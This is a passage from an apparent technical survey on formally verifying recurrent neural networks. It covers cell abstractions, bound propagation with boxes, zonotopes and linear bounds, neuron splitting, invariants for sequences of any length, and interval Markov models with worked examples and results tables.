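One way to combine the two approaches is to take the cells from an estimated chain and compute the arrows from the network's weights. In principle this is sound, because the proof of simulation doesn't depend on where the cells come from. Abate and colleagues combine data and proof in a similar way. They train a small network to approximate a system's equations at sampled points, and then a solver searches the whole region of interest for a point where the error exceeds a chosen bound. If it finds one, they add it to the samples and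 retrain. If no such point exists, the small network plus a disturbance up to that bound covers everything the system can do.

The cells of an estimated chain are harder to use, partly because they may not cover every reachable hidden state. DeepStellar's grid, for example, covers only the range between the smallest and largest recorded values. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, likewise say that incomplete recordings limit what model checking can achieve. One can add a cell for all other states, but it is so large that it will often have arrows to nearly all the other cells, which leaves little that can be proved once a run can enter it.

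To do without this extra cell, one needs a region that contains the starting vector and that no allowed input can move a hidden state out of. Every reachable hidden state then lies inside it. For the alarm network, the range from 0 to 1 works. A range estimated from recordings with at most eight 1s in a row would run from 0 to $255/256$, but a ninth 1 would take the hidden state outside it, to $511/512$. Clusters from k-means leave no gaps, because every vector has a nearest centre. But the outer clusters extend to infinity, so they need a proven outer boundary before a box can enclose them.

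The other problem is that a DeepStellar cell limits only the few principal components that the method keeps and leaves all other directions free. Suppose a network has two neurons with values between $-1$ and 1, and the first neuron's new value is the average of the two old values. The cells divide only the first neuron's range, into 20 intervals of width 0.1. If the first neuron starts in the cell from 0 to 0.1, its new value can be anywhere from $-0.5$ to 0.55, because the second neuron could have any value. This range touches 11 of the 20 cells. If the second neuron stayed within 0.02 of zero, the range would be $-0.01$ to 0.06, which touches only two.

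The effect grows with the number of free neurons. For example, if the cells of a 128-neuron tanh network restrict only three neurons, the other 125 are free. If each free neuron has a weight of 0.1 in the update of some neuron, together they can shift that neuron's value before the tanh by up to 12.5 in either direction. This shift is enough to cover almost the entire range of outputs, so the cell has arrows to nearly every interval for that neuron.

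Principal components cause an additional problem for boxes because each component usually combines many neurons. For example, a cell might contain all hidden states where the sum of two neurons is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. This is a narrow diagonal strip, but it includes points near $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the smallest box around it is the full square from $-1$ to $1$ in both directions. The box no longer restricts the sum, which is the information the cell was supposed to keep.

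Such cells are useful only if the dropped directions are limited too. One can choose limits from the recorded values, and in the two-neuron example, limiting the second neuron to within 0.02 of zero would reduce the number of arrows from 11 to 2. But the abstraction is sound only if no allowed input can take the second neuron outside those limits, and proving that requires bounds on all the neurons, including those the clustering ignored.

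## Propagating guaranteed bounds through a recurrent network

We can prove properties of a network's first few steps without using cells. We start from the set of all allowed inputs and compute, for each step, a set that contains every hidden state the network could have reached by then. If none of these sets contains a bad hidden state, no allowed input leads to one within those steps.

This is a use of abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented as a common framework for kinds of program analysis that had seemed unrelated. The sets have a simple shape, so that a computer can store and transform them. The first set, $S_0$, contains only the network's starting vector. Each later set must satisfy

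$$\delta(h, x_t) \in S_t \quad \text{for all } h \in S_{t-1} \text{ and all allowed } x_t.$$

By induction, $S_t$ then contains every hidden state that the network can reach in $t$ steps. For the alarm network, intervals are enough. If the hidden state lies between 0 and $u$ and the input lies between 0 and 1, the next hidden state lies between 0 and $u/2 + 1/2$. If the hidden state starts at 0, its upper bound after $n$ steps is $1 - 2^{-n}$. After nine steps the bound is $511/512$, below the threshold of $1023/1024$. This proves that no alarm occurs in the first nine steps, which the three-cell abstraction could not prove.

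The sets are usually larger than necessary, so a correct network can fail the check. *Abstract Interpretation*, an online introduction to the field, explains that no tool can avoid such false alarms for all programs. Most verifiers allow some false alarms in order to run faster.

Most research on recurrent networks applies the method to robustness. A network is robust on a sequence it classifies as $j$ if the label stays the same whenever each element changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A proof of this is called a certificate.

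### Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds

The simplest shape is the box from the previous section. A box can't represent links between neurons, so the bounds can get looser at every step. Suppose a network with two neurons rotates its hidden state by 45 degrees at each step, and the possible hidden states initially form an upright square. After one step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners that contain no possible states, so the new box is wider by another factor of $\sqrt2$. After ten steps, the box is $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$ times as wide as the original square, although the true set is again an upright square of the original size.

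This is the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the growth factor for a rotation by any angle $\theta$ as $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Under any linear update, boxes grow as if every weight had been replaced by its absolute value, so cancellation between positive and negative weights in the network doesn't tighten the bounds.

Boxes can even grow without limit while the network's own hidden states stay small. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two neurons:

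$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad |x_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

Each step rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so its distance from zero never exceeds $4.7\varepsilon$. But the box gets 20% wider at every step, not counting what the input adds. After 50 steps it reaches about $22{,}700\varepsilon$ in each direction.

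A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect for linear updates. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators, and contains all points

$$c + \lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1.$$

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Rotating its centre and generators rotates the zonotope exactly. Activation functions are harder to handle. Each neuron whose range crosses zero before a ReLU typically adds a new generator, so a network with 128 neurons could add 12,800 generators in 100 steps. Tools therefore merge generators, which encloses the set in a simpler shape but can bring back the wrapping effect, as *RAZeR* (2026) illustrates.

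A third approach, linear bounds, stores two linear functions of the previous step's neurons for each neuron, one that is never below its value and one that is never above it. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for an $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the next step subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. A box puts each neuron between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between $-1$ and $1$. Linear bounds put each neuron between $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. The $x/2$ cancels in the subtraction, so the difference lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. This is tighter than the box but still not exact, because the bounds don't record that the two neurons are always equal. A standard zonotope gives the same result in this example.

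The choice of shape matters a great deal for real recurrent networks. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer networks to classify film reviews, then measured the largest change to a single token that each method could certify as harmless at different distances from the end of the text. In GRUs and LSTMs, two gated designs, the largest change that boxes could certify fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value within 16 tokens, and at 128 tokens boxes certified nothing. Zonotopes with up to 2,048 generators kept at least a tenth of the initial value for most documents, at 128 tokens with the GRU and at 512 tokens with the LSTM. Linear bounds kept a tenth at 64 tokens for every document tested, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute. The true effect of a small change typically faded with distance in these networks, so the boxes themselves caused the collapse in the change they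 could certify.

### Carrying linear bounds back through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, introduced linear bounds for recurrent networks. Let $z_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b$ be the vector that goes into the activation function at step $t$, and suppose that one of its entries, $z$, lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, ReLU leaves $z$ unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns 0. The bounds are exact in both cases. If the interval crosses zero, ReLU has a bend inside it, and Lin and Hong, whose verifier builds on POPQORN, use two parallel lines:

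$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. The vertical gap between them is $-lu/(u-l)$. For an interval from $-1$ to $1$ the gap is $1/2$, while for one from $-0.01$ to $1$ it is about $0.01$. The bounds are therefore loosest when zero is near the middle of a wide interval.

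We next bound a class's score, $F_j = V_j h_m + c_j$, which is a linear function of the last hidden state. To get an upper bound, we replace each neuron in $h_m$ with its upper line if its coefficient in $V_j$ is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of $z_m$, and therefore of $h_{m-1}$ and $x_m$. We then replace the neurons in $h_{m-1}$ in the same way, using the signs of their new coefficients, and continue back to the first time step, until the bound depends only on the inputs and the known starting vector.

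A two-step example shows the procedure. Let the alarm network's first input be within 0.2 of 0.5 and its second within 0.2 of 1. At the first step, the value before the ReLU is $x_1 - 0.5$, which lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2, so

$$\frac{x_1 - 0.5}{2} \;\le\; h_1 \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - 0.3}{2}.$$

At the second step, the value before the ReLU is always positive, so $h_2 = h_1/2 + x_2 - 0.5$ exactly. Substituting the upper line for $h_1$ gives $h_2 \le (x_1 - 0.3)/4 + x_2 - 0.5$, which is at most 0.8. Substituting the lower line gives a lower bound of 0.25. The true range is 0.3 to 0.8, and the lower bound is too low because the lower line allows $h_1$ to be $-0.1$, which ReLU never produces. Boxes give the exact range here, since the network's only recurrent weight is positive and nothing needs to cancel, so linear bounds are not always tighter than boxes.

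In general, let $\Lambda_t$ be the row of coefficients on $z_t$ after the lines for step $t$ have replaced the neurons, and let $\eta_t$ collect the constant terms of those lines. The upper bound for the score, over all allowed changes to the original inputs $x_t^0$, is

$$\overline{F}_j = \Lambda_1 W h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left( \Lambda_t U x_t^0 + \varepsilon \|\Lambda_t U\|_q + \Lambda_t b + \eta_t \right) + c_j.$$

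The term with $\varepsilon$ is the most that the allowed changes at step $t$ can add. If every number in the input may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Choosing the opposite lines gives a lower bound $\underline{F}_j$. The network keeps label $j$ under all allowed changes if $\underline{F}_j > \overline{F}_i$ for every other class $i$.

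The lines at each step depend on $l$ and $u$. The same procedure computes these values, starting with the first step and working forward, so each step needs its own pass back to the beginning. Ko and colleagues find the largest $\varepsilon$ with a certificate by binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

The researchers tested POPQORN on networks that read images of handwritten digits in slices. With 64 neurons and four slices, POPQORN certified an average change of 0.022 per pixel, while the smallest successful attack they found averaged 0.296. With 14 slices, the certified value fell to 0.009, while the smallest attack found averaged 0.327. In each case, the true limit lies between the certified value and the attack value. The certified value more than halved even though the network became no easier to attack, which suggests that much of the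 fall comes from accumulated error in the bounds.

The final comparison also loses information, because it bounds each score separately. Suppose one class scores $h + 0.1$ and another scores $h$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. The first class always scores higher, but its lower bound is 0.1 and the other's upper bound is 1, so the certificate fails. Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this, since $h$ cancels.

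### Planes for the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and decides how much to keep, add and output by multiplying by gates:

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t) \odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t) \odot \tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t) \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ are linear functions of the input and the previous hidden state. Each product depends on two variables, so its graph is a curved surface, and the bounds have to be planes instead of lines. POPQORN searches for these planes by gradient descent, which is slow and may not find the best ones.

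Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a faster verifier, PROVER. To find a lower plane for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ over a rectangle of possible values, PROVER picks 100 random points in the rectangle and uses a linear program to find the plane that lies below the surface at all of these points with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the surface between the points, so PROVER calculates the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. This calculation is exact because the violation can only be largest at a corner of the rectangle or where certain derivatives are zero, and finding those places means solving polynomial equations of degree at most four. The resulting bound is therefore sound whichever points were picked, though the choice of points affects how tight it is.

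The plane that fits the surface best may not help the proof most, so PROVER's second addition is to compute five planes for each bound, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in triangles within it. All five hold over the whole rectangle, and so does any weighted average of them. PROVER then uses gradient descent to choose the weights that give the highest lower bound on the difference between the correct score and a rival score. In a small worked example, the best-fitting planes give a lower bound of $-0.11$, while a weighted average raises it to 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

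On a digit classifier with seven slices and 32 LSTM units, both versions of PROVER certified robustness to larger changes than POPQORN did. For changes to the first slice, the hardest case, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, PROVER with weighted planes took 348 seconds, and PROVER with single planes took 65 seconds. Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers, including the step that converts sound into frequencies before it enters the network. When they replaced the linear bounds in that step with intervals, the share of recordings certified using single planes fell from 70% to 20% at one noise level.

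Errors still accumulate over time. With changes of up to 0.01 in every slice, weighted planes certified 91% of images for a network with four slices but 63% for one with seven.

In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the criterion for choosing planes. The lower and upper planes and the sides of the rectangle enclose a prism with slanted ends. The group's tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the prism's height at the centre, which determines its volume, and a stand-in for its surface area, which measures how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. The table shows the percentage of digit images certified with single planes and changes of up to 0.012. RNN-Guard is a verifier that uses a variant of zonotopes.

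| Slices | LSTM units | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to choosing the two planes together. But both quantities are sums of a part that depends only on the upper plane and a part that depends only on the lower plane, and each plane has its own constraints, so choosing the planes separately by the same criterion would give equally good results. PROVER's criterion already amounts to minimising the volume when it uses very many sample points, so the new element is the penalty on steep planes. A plausible reason it helps is that steep planes have large coefficients, which the backward substitution multiplies again at every earlier step.

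DeepPrism's advantage was smaller on one set of speech commands, where it certified 46% of recordings and PROVER certified 44%. The difference on digits was also small when both tools used weighted averages of several planes. Dividing the rectangle more finely had a larger effect. With changes of up to 0.017, DeepPrism certified 45% of images using four triangles and 76% using 16 small rectangles, which took about twice as long.

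### Splitting the neurons that cause the most error

Better planes reduce the error at every neuron a little, while Lin and Hong remove it completely at a few neurons. If a neuron's value before the ReLU may lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, they consider two cases. The value is either between 0 and $u$, where ReLU leaves it unchanged, or between $l$ and 0, where ReLU returns 0, so neither case needs an approximation at that neuron. The verifier recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each case and certifies the input if both cases succeed.

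In an example from Lin and Hong, plain propagation gives the correct class a score of at least 0.18 and its closest rival a score of at most 0.21, so the certificate fails. A neuron at the first step ranges from $-0.04$ to 0.09. Splitting this range at zero changes the two bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case. The correct class's lower bound exceeds its rival's upper bound in both cases, so the certificate holds.

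Each split can double the number of cases, so the choice of neurons matters. The verifier uses SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output, to rank the neurons whose ranges cross zero. It keeps the top five and splits them from the earliest time step to the latest, because an error at an early step affects every later step. It makes at most 31 splits, the number needed for five levels of branching. SHAP scores are estimates, but a poor ranking can't produce a false certificate, since it affects only where the verifier splits.

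For tanh, which has no sharp bend, splitting makes the bounds tighter but not exact. In LSTMs, the best split point is often not zero, so the verifier searches for the point that minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

Lin and Hong tested plain recurrent networks on the first 50 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which the networks read as sequences. For each image, they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until plain propagation failed, and then tried splitting at that $\varepsilon$. The table shows how many of the failed images splitting recovered for ReLU networks.

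| Steps | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

In this experiment, an image counts as "failed" if plain propagation stopped certifying it at some $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1, even if it had succeeded at smaller values. In most of the networks, all 50 images failed. Under this definition, recovering an image may extend its certificate by only 0.001. The experiment measures how often splitting gains at least that much, but not the total gain.

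Splitting helps less as sequences get longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. On sequences of pen strokes from handwritten digits, it recovered 20 of 50 samples with 30 steps and 16 ReLU neurons, but only 5 of 50 with 45 steps. With 128 tanh neurons and 40 steps, it recovered none. For small LSTMs, the best result was 38 of 49 with eight units and two steps, which fell to 15 of 50 with seven steps.

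As with any sound method, a failure to certify robustness is inconclusive. Showing that the network is fragile requires a concrete altered input that changes the label.

### Sequences of any length

All these verifiers unroll the network to a fixed number of steps. A certificate for seven slices doesn't cover an eighth, and the computation grows with the length. To cover every length, one needs an invariant, which is a region of hidden states that no allowed input can lead out of, like the one in the previous section. Suppose each input to the alarm network is between 0 and 0.9. If the hidden state is at most 0.8, the next one is at most $0.4 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.8$. The network starts at 0, so its hidden state never exceeds 0.8 and the alarm never goes off, however long the input is.

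In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) search for invariants automatically. Their invariants can change with time, and bound each neuron by a multiple of the number of steps so far. In one of their examples, a single neuron computes $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs between $-3$ and 3. The proposed invariant is that the hidden state is at most $3n$ after $n$ inputs. This holds at the start, and if it holds after $n$ inputs, the next hidden state is at most $3n + 3$. The output therefore stays below 16 for the first five steps.

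Both parts of the proof need only one copy of the network. The tool replaces the previous hidden state with an ordinary input that can take any value the invariant allows, and adds the step number as another input. A solver for networks without loops then checks whether one update can break the invariant, and whether any allowed value leads to a bad output. The tool finds the multiple by binary search when there is a single neuron, and uses an optimisation program to find all the multiples together when there are several neurons that affect each other.

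On a small speaker-recognition network, the tool completed a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 queries on six networks with two to eight recurrent neurons per hidden layer. Each query tested whether changes of up to 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker overtake the most likely one after 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved that they could not in 1,919 cases (67%), and the other 931 were inconclusive.

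Each of these questions still has a maximum number of steps, and the success rate fell as that number rose. Jacoby and colleagues explain that their bounds grow with time, while the neurons' actual values usually don't grow much. The same problem occurs in the alarm network with inputs up to 0.9, where the best invariant of their form bounds the hidden state by $0.4n$ after $n$ inputs. This rules out an alarm for the first two inputs but not for the third, although the constant bound of 0.8 rules one out after any number of inputs.

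One can look for a constant bound by propagating a box until it stops growing. If it keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts, one can guess a slightly larger box and check that no input leads out of it. Cousot and Cousot described general methods for sequences of sets that never settle. But there may be no suitable invariant set of the chosen shape. In Xie and Alanwar's example of rotation and shrinking, no bounded box is invariant, but a disc of radius $4.7\varepsilon$ is.

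Boxes work better for some newer designs, such as Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Each number in Mamba's state follows the rule $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and both $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the layer's input but not on the state. This update does not rotate the state, so boxes lose precision only in bounding $a_t$ and $u_t$. For example, if $a_t$ is always 0.9 and $u_t$ is always within 0.01 of zero, a state starting from zero stays within $0.01/(1 - 0.9) = 0.1$ of zero forever.

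Xie and Alanwar used this property to certify small classifiers for documents that follow any number of copies of a given text, where each copy can be changed separately. The time needed doesn't depend on the number of copies. The method certified at most 0.5% of documents for any model with ordinary training. After training designed for such certificates, minGRU, a simplified gated network, classified 84% of unaltered documents correctly, and the method certified 72% of documents against synonym replacement. A stronger certificate covers every preceding text that uses only tokens from a given set. It succeeded for 76% of documents when the set contained one token and for none when it contained eight.

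## Interval Markov models that bound probabilities

An interval Markov model gives each transition a range that is guaranteed to contain its probability. Bound propagation shows which hidden states a network can reach but not how likely it is to reach them, and an estimated chain gives probabilities without a guarantee. An interval Markov model that also has a choice of actions in each state is called an interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP.

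### Bounds over a cell instead of an average

As before, $p(h, B)$ is the probability that the next hidden state lies in cell $B$ when the current one is $h$. The interval for the move from cell $A$ to cell $B$ runs from the smallest to the largest value of this probability over all hidden states in $A$:

$$\check P(A,B) = \min_{h \in A} p(h,B), \qquad \hat P(A,B) = \max_{h \in A} p(h,B).$$

A wider interval is also sound, so if the exact minimum and maximum are too hard to compute, a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum are enough.

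The counter from the earlier sections shows how an interval differs from an estimated probability. Its cell "running" contains $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The probability of an error at the next step is 0 from $h_0$ and $h_1$ and $1/2$ from $h_2$, so the interval from "running" to "error" is 0 to $1/2$. The estimated chain instead uses the average over all visits to the cell, $1/6$.

With a million departures, a confidence interval around that average runs from 0.165 to 0.168. This excludes both 0 and $1/2$, the only error probabilities that hidden states in the cell have. The confidence interval shrinks as data accumulate because it measures uncertainty about the average. Only smaller cells can narrow the interval from 0 to $1/2$, since its width reflects how much the hidden states in a cell differ.

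### Value iteration with an adversary

The intervals leave many distributions open. Let $\mathcal{P}(A)$ be the set of all distributions over the next cell that respect the bounds for $A$ and sum to one, and imagine an adversary who picks one of them at every step. To get a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target within $k$ steps, we let the adversary try to prevent it:

$$\underline{v}_k(A) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(A)} \sum_{B} P(B)\, \underline{v}_{k-1}(B).$$

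Target cells always have the value 1, and all other cells start at $\underline{v}_0 = 0$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper bound $\overline{v}_k$. This method, usually called robust value iteration, adds one optimisation to the recursion for an ordinary Markov chain. In an interval MDP, a controller who wants to reach the target first chooses the action with the highest value, and the adversary then picks the probabilities for that action.

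The minimum is easy to compute by giving each next cell its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability in order of increasing value, filling each cell to its upper bound before moving to the next. Suppose three cells have values 0, 0.5 and 1 and intervals $[0.1, 0.4]$, $[0.2, 0.6]$ and $[0.3, 0.5]$. The lower bounds sum to 0.6, leaving 0.4. The first cell gets 0.3 of this and the second gets 0.1, so the minimum is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.45$. Assigning the remaining probability in order of decreasing value instead gives the maximum, 0.7.

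The true probability lies between the two results, by induction on the number of steps. Let $v_k(h)$ be the network's own probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps from $h$, and suppose that $\underline{v}_{k-1}(B)$ is at most $v_{k-1}(h')$ for every hidden state $h'$ in every cell $B$. For any $h$ in a non-target cell $A$,

$$v_k(h) \;\ge\; \sum_B p(h,B)\, \underline{v}_{k-1}(B) \;\ge\; \underline{v}_k(A).$$

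The second inequality holds because the network's own distribution $p(h,\cdot)$ is one of those the adversary could have picked. The argument for the upper bound is the same with the signs reversed. Neither argument requires lumpable cells or knowing how often the network visits each hidden state. If only part of a cell belongs to the target, the cell must count as target for the upper bound and as non-target for the lower bound.

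### What the inputs must satisfy

The definition of $p(h,B)$ assumes that the hidden state determines the probabilities of the next step. This is true if the inputs are independent of the past and we know how likely each one is. Neither condition holds for text and most other real inputs.

The proof only requires the probabilities of the next cell to stay within the bounds, whatever has happened so far. Suppose the counter's forward token has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that may depend on all earlier tokens. With one cell per hidden state, the probability of an error within three steps lies between $0.4^3 = 0.064$ and $0.6^3 = 0.216$.

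Another way is to put the relevant history into the state. In the even-or-odd network from an earlier section, the input repeats the previous symbol nine times in ten, so the probability of a 1 is always between 0.1 and 0.9. An interval model with the same two cells bounds the probability of three switches in a row between 0.001 and 0.73, which is correct but too wide to be much use. If each cell also records the previous symbol, every interval narrows to a single number and the model gives the true value, about 0.41.

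Neither approach works well for human text. A given word is almost certain after some phrases and almost impossible after others, so bounds that hold after every possible past run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The interval model is then little more informative than a nondeterministic abstraction. The relevant history might also be the whole text. Networks that sample their own next step are easier to handle, because the softmax layer gives the probabilities, which we can compute from the network's state.

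### The counter with one, two and three cells

The table compares interval models and estimated chains of the counter when a fair coin decides each move. The true probability of an error is 0.125 within three steps and 0.95 within ten.

| Cells besides "error" | Intervals, 3 steps | Estimated chain, 3 steps | Intervals, 10 steps | Estimated chain, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{h_0, h_1, h_2\}$ | 0 to 0.875 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.999 | 0.84 |
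| $\{h_0, h_1\}$, $\{h_2\}$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.89 |
| $\{h_0\}$, $\{h_1\}$, $\{h_2\}$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With one cell, an adversary can maximize the probability of an error within three steps by picking an error probability of $1/2$ at every step, which gives $1 - (1/2)^3 = 7/8$. Picking 0 at every step prevents an error.

With two cells, the interval from $\{h_0,h_1\}$ to $\{h_2\}$ is 0 to $1/2$, because only $h_1$ can make that move. The probability of moving from $\{h_2\}$ to the error is exactly $1/2$. In the worst case, two heads in three tosses are therefore enough to reach the error, which gives a probability of $1/2$. The estimated chain with the same cells uses $1/4$ for the first move, since runs spend four steps on average in $\{h_0,h_1\}$ and one of them leads to $h_2$. In that chain, the probability of reaching the error within three steps is $9/32$,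 or about 0.28.

With three cells, every hidden state has its own cell, so each interval is a single number and both models are exact.

Suppose we want to check that the probability of an error within three steps is at most 0.2, which is true. Checking the two-cell estimated chain gives the wrong answer. The two-cell interval model is inconclusive, because it bounds the probability only between 0 and 0.5. If the limit is 0.6 instead, the interval model proves the statement. The estimated chain also gives the right answer in that case, but we can't tell from the chain alone that the answer is reliable.

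The lower bounds for merged cells stay at 0 however many steps we allow, even though the counter is certain to reach the error eventually. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call a model "unstable" if it has an interval with a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, as this one does. In such a model the adversary can remove a transition, so properties without a time limit depend on the adversary's choices, as in a game. If the lower bound from "running" to "error" were 0.001, the error would be certain in the long run whatever the adversary did. In a stable model, we can therefore check which events are certain or impossible by looking only at which transitions exist, as in an ordinary MDP.

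### Computing the intervals for a neural network

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, compute intervals for networks that predict the next state of a physical system, such as a car, from its current state. The model applies the network again and again to its own output and adds Gaussian noise (the familiar bell curve) at every step:

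$$x_{k+1} = f_a(x_k) + v_k.$$

The action $a$ selects one of several networks, such as one for each steering controller. This setup resembles a recurrent network with a very small hidden state, except that the randomness comes from the noise instead of from the inputs.

Linear bounds of the kind used in the previous section first enclose all the values that $f_a$ can take on a cell. The rest is a question about the bell curve. In one dimension, if the network's prediction is $z$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of landing in a cell from $l$ to $u$ is

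$$\Phi\left(\frac{u - z}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{l - z}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is largest when $z$ is as close as possible to the middle of the target cell and smallest when $z$ is as far away as possible, so two evaluations give the interval. If the target cell runs from 0.5 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the prediction lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the interval is 0.22 to 0.37. If a smaller starting cell narrows the prediction to between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval becomes 0.31 to 0.37. With more dimensions, a change of coordinates makes the noise independent in each direction, and the probability is a product of such terms.

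The method starts with a few large cells and repeatedly splits those that cause the most uncertainty. It scores each cell by multiplying the gap between its final upper and lower bounds by the total width of the intervals leading into it. For a system with two state variables and networks of three layers with 20 neurons each, the process took 65 seconds and ended with 1,500 cells. With five state variables and networks of five layers with 100 neurons each, it took about two hours and ended with about 15,000 cells.

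Adams and colleagues mostly report a verdict for each starting cell instead of interval widths. A cell passes if the lower bound on its probability of success is at least 0.95, fails if the upper bound is below 0.95, and otherwise remains undecided. For the system with five variables, they could guarantee that many starting states almost always succeed or almost never do. The guarantee covers the network plus its assumed noise, so it applies to the real car only as far as the network describes the car correctly.

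Recurrent networks are left for future work. Obstacles include the size of the hidden state and the source of randomness. Gaussian noise makes $p(h,B)$ change smoothly with $h$, so smaller cells have narrower intervals. In a recurrent network driven by a fair coin, $p(h,B)$ jumps between 0, $1/2$ and 1, so the intervals don't narrow gradually as the cells shrink.

### Intervals for a policy that acts at random

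*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers networks that sample actions from the probabilities given by a softmax layer. The environment is deterministic and its equations are known. The action probabilities may vary widely within one region of states, so the method computes an interval for each action's probability in that region.

The method first finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give each action in the region by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which ReLU neurons are active. An action's softmax probability rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise, so the extreme scores give bounds on the probability. For two actions whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, the bounds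 are 0.27 and 0.73. If the two scores are always equal, the true probability is always $1/2$, but the bounds are still this wide because the method treats the scores separately.

If the widest interval in a region is wider than a chosen limit, the method splits the region. To save time, it first samples 1,000 states and splits the region without solving the optimisation problem if their probabilities differ by more than the limit.

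The table shows some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The octagons are shapes whose sides may be diagonal. "Reuse" means that the method replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but loses precision.

| Task | Steps | Shape | Widest interval allowed | Reuse | Model states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
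| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | no | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

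All three bounds for the bouncing ball concern the same network and the same starting states. The octagons prove that the network can't fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is entirely abstraction error. For cruise control, the true probability is at most 0.031, so nearly all of the 0.62 is also abstraction error.

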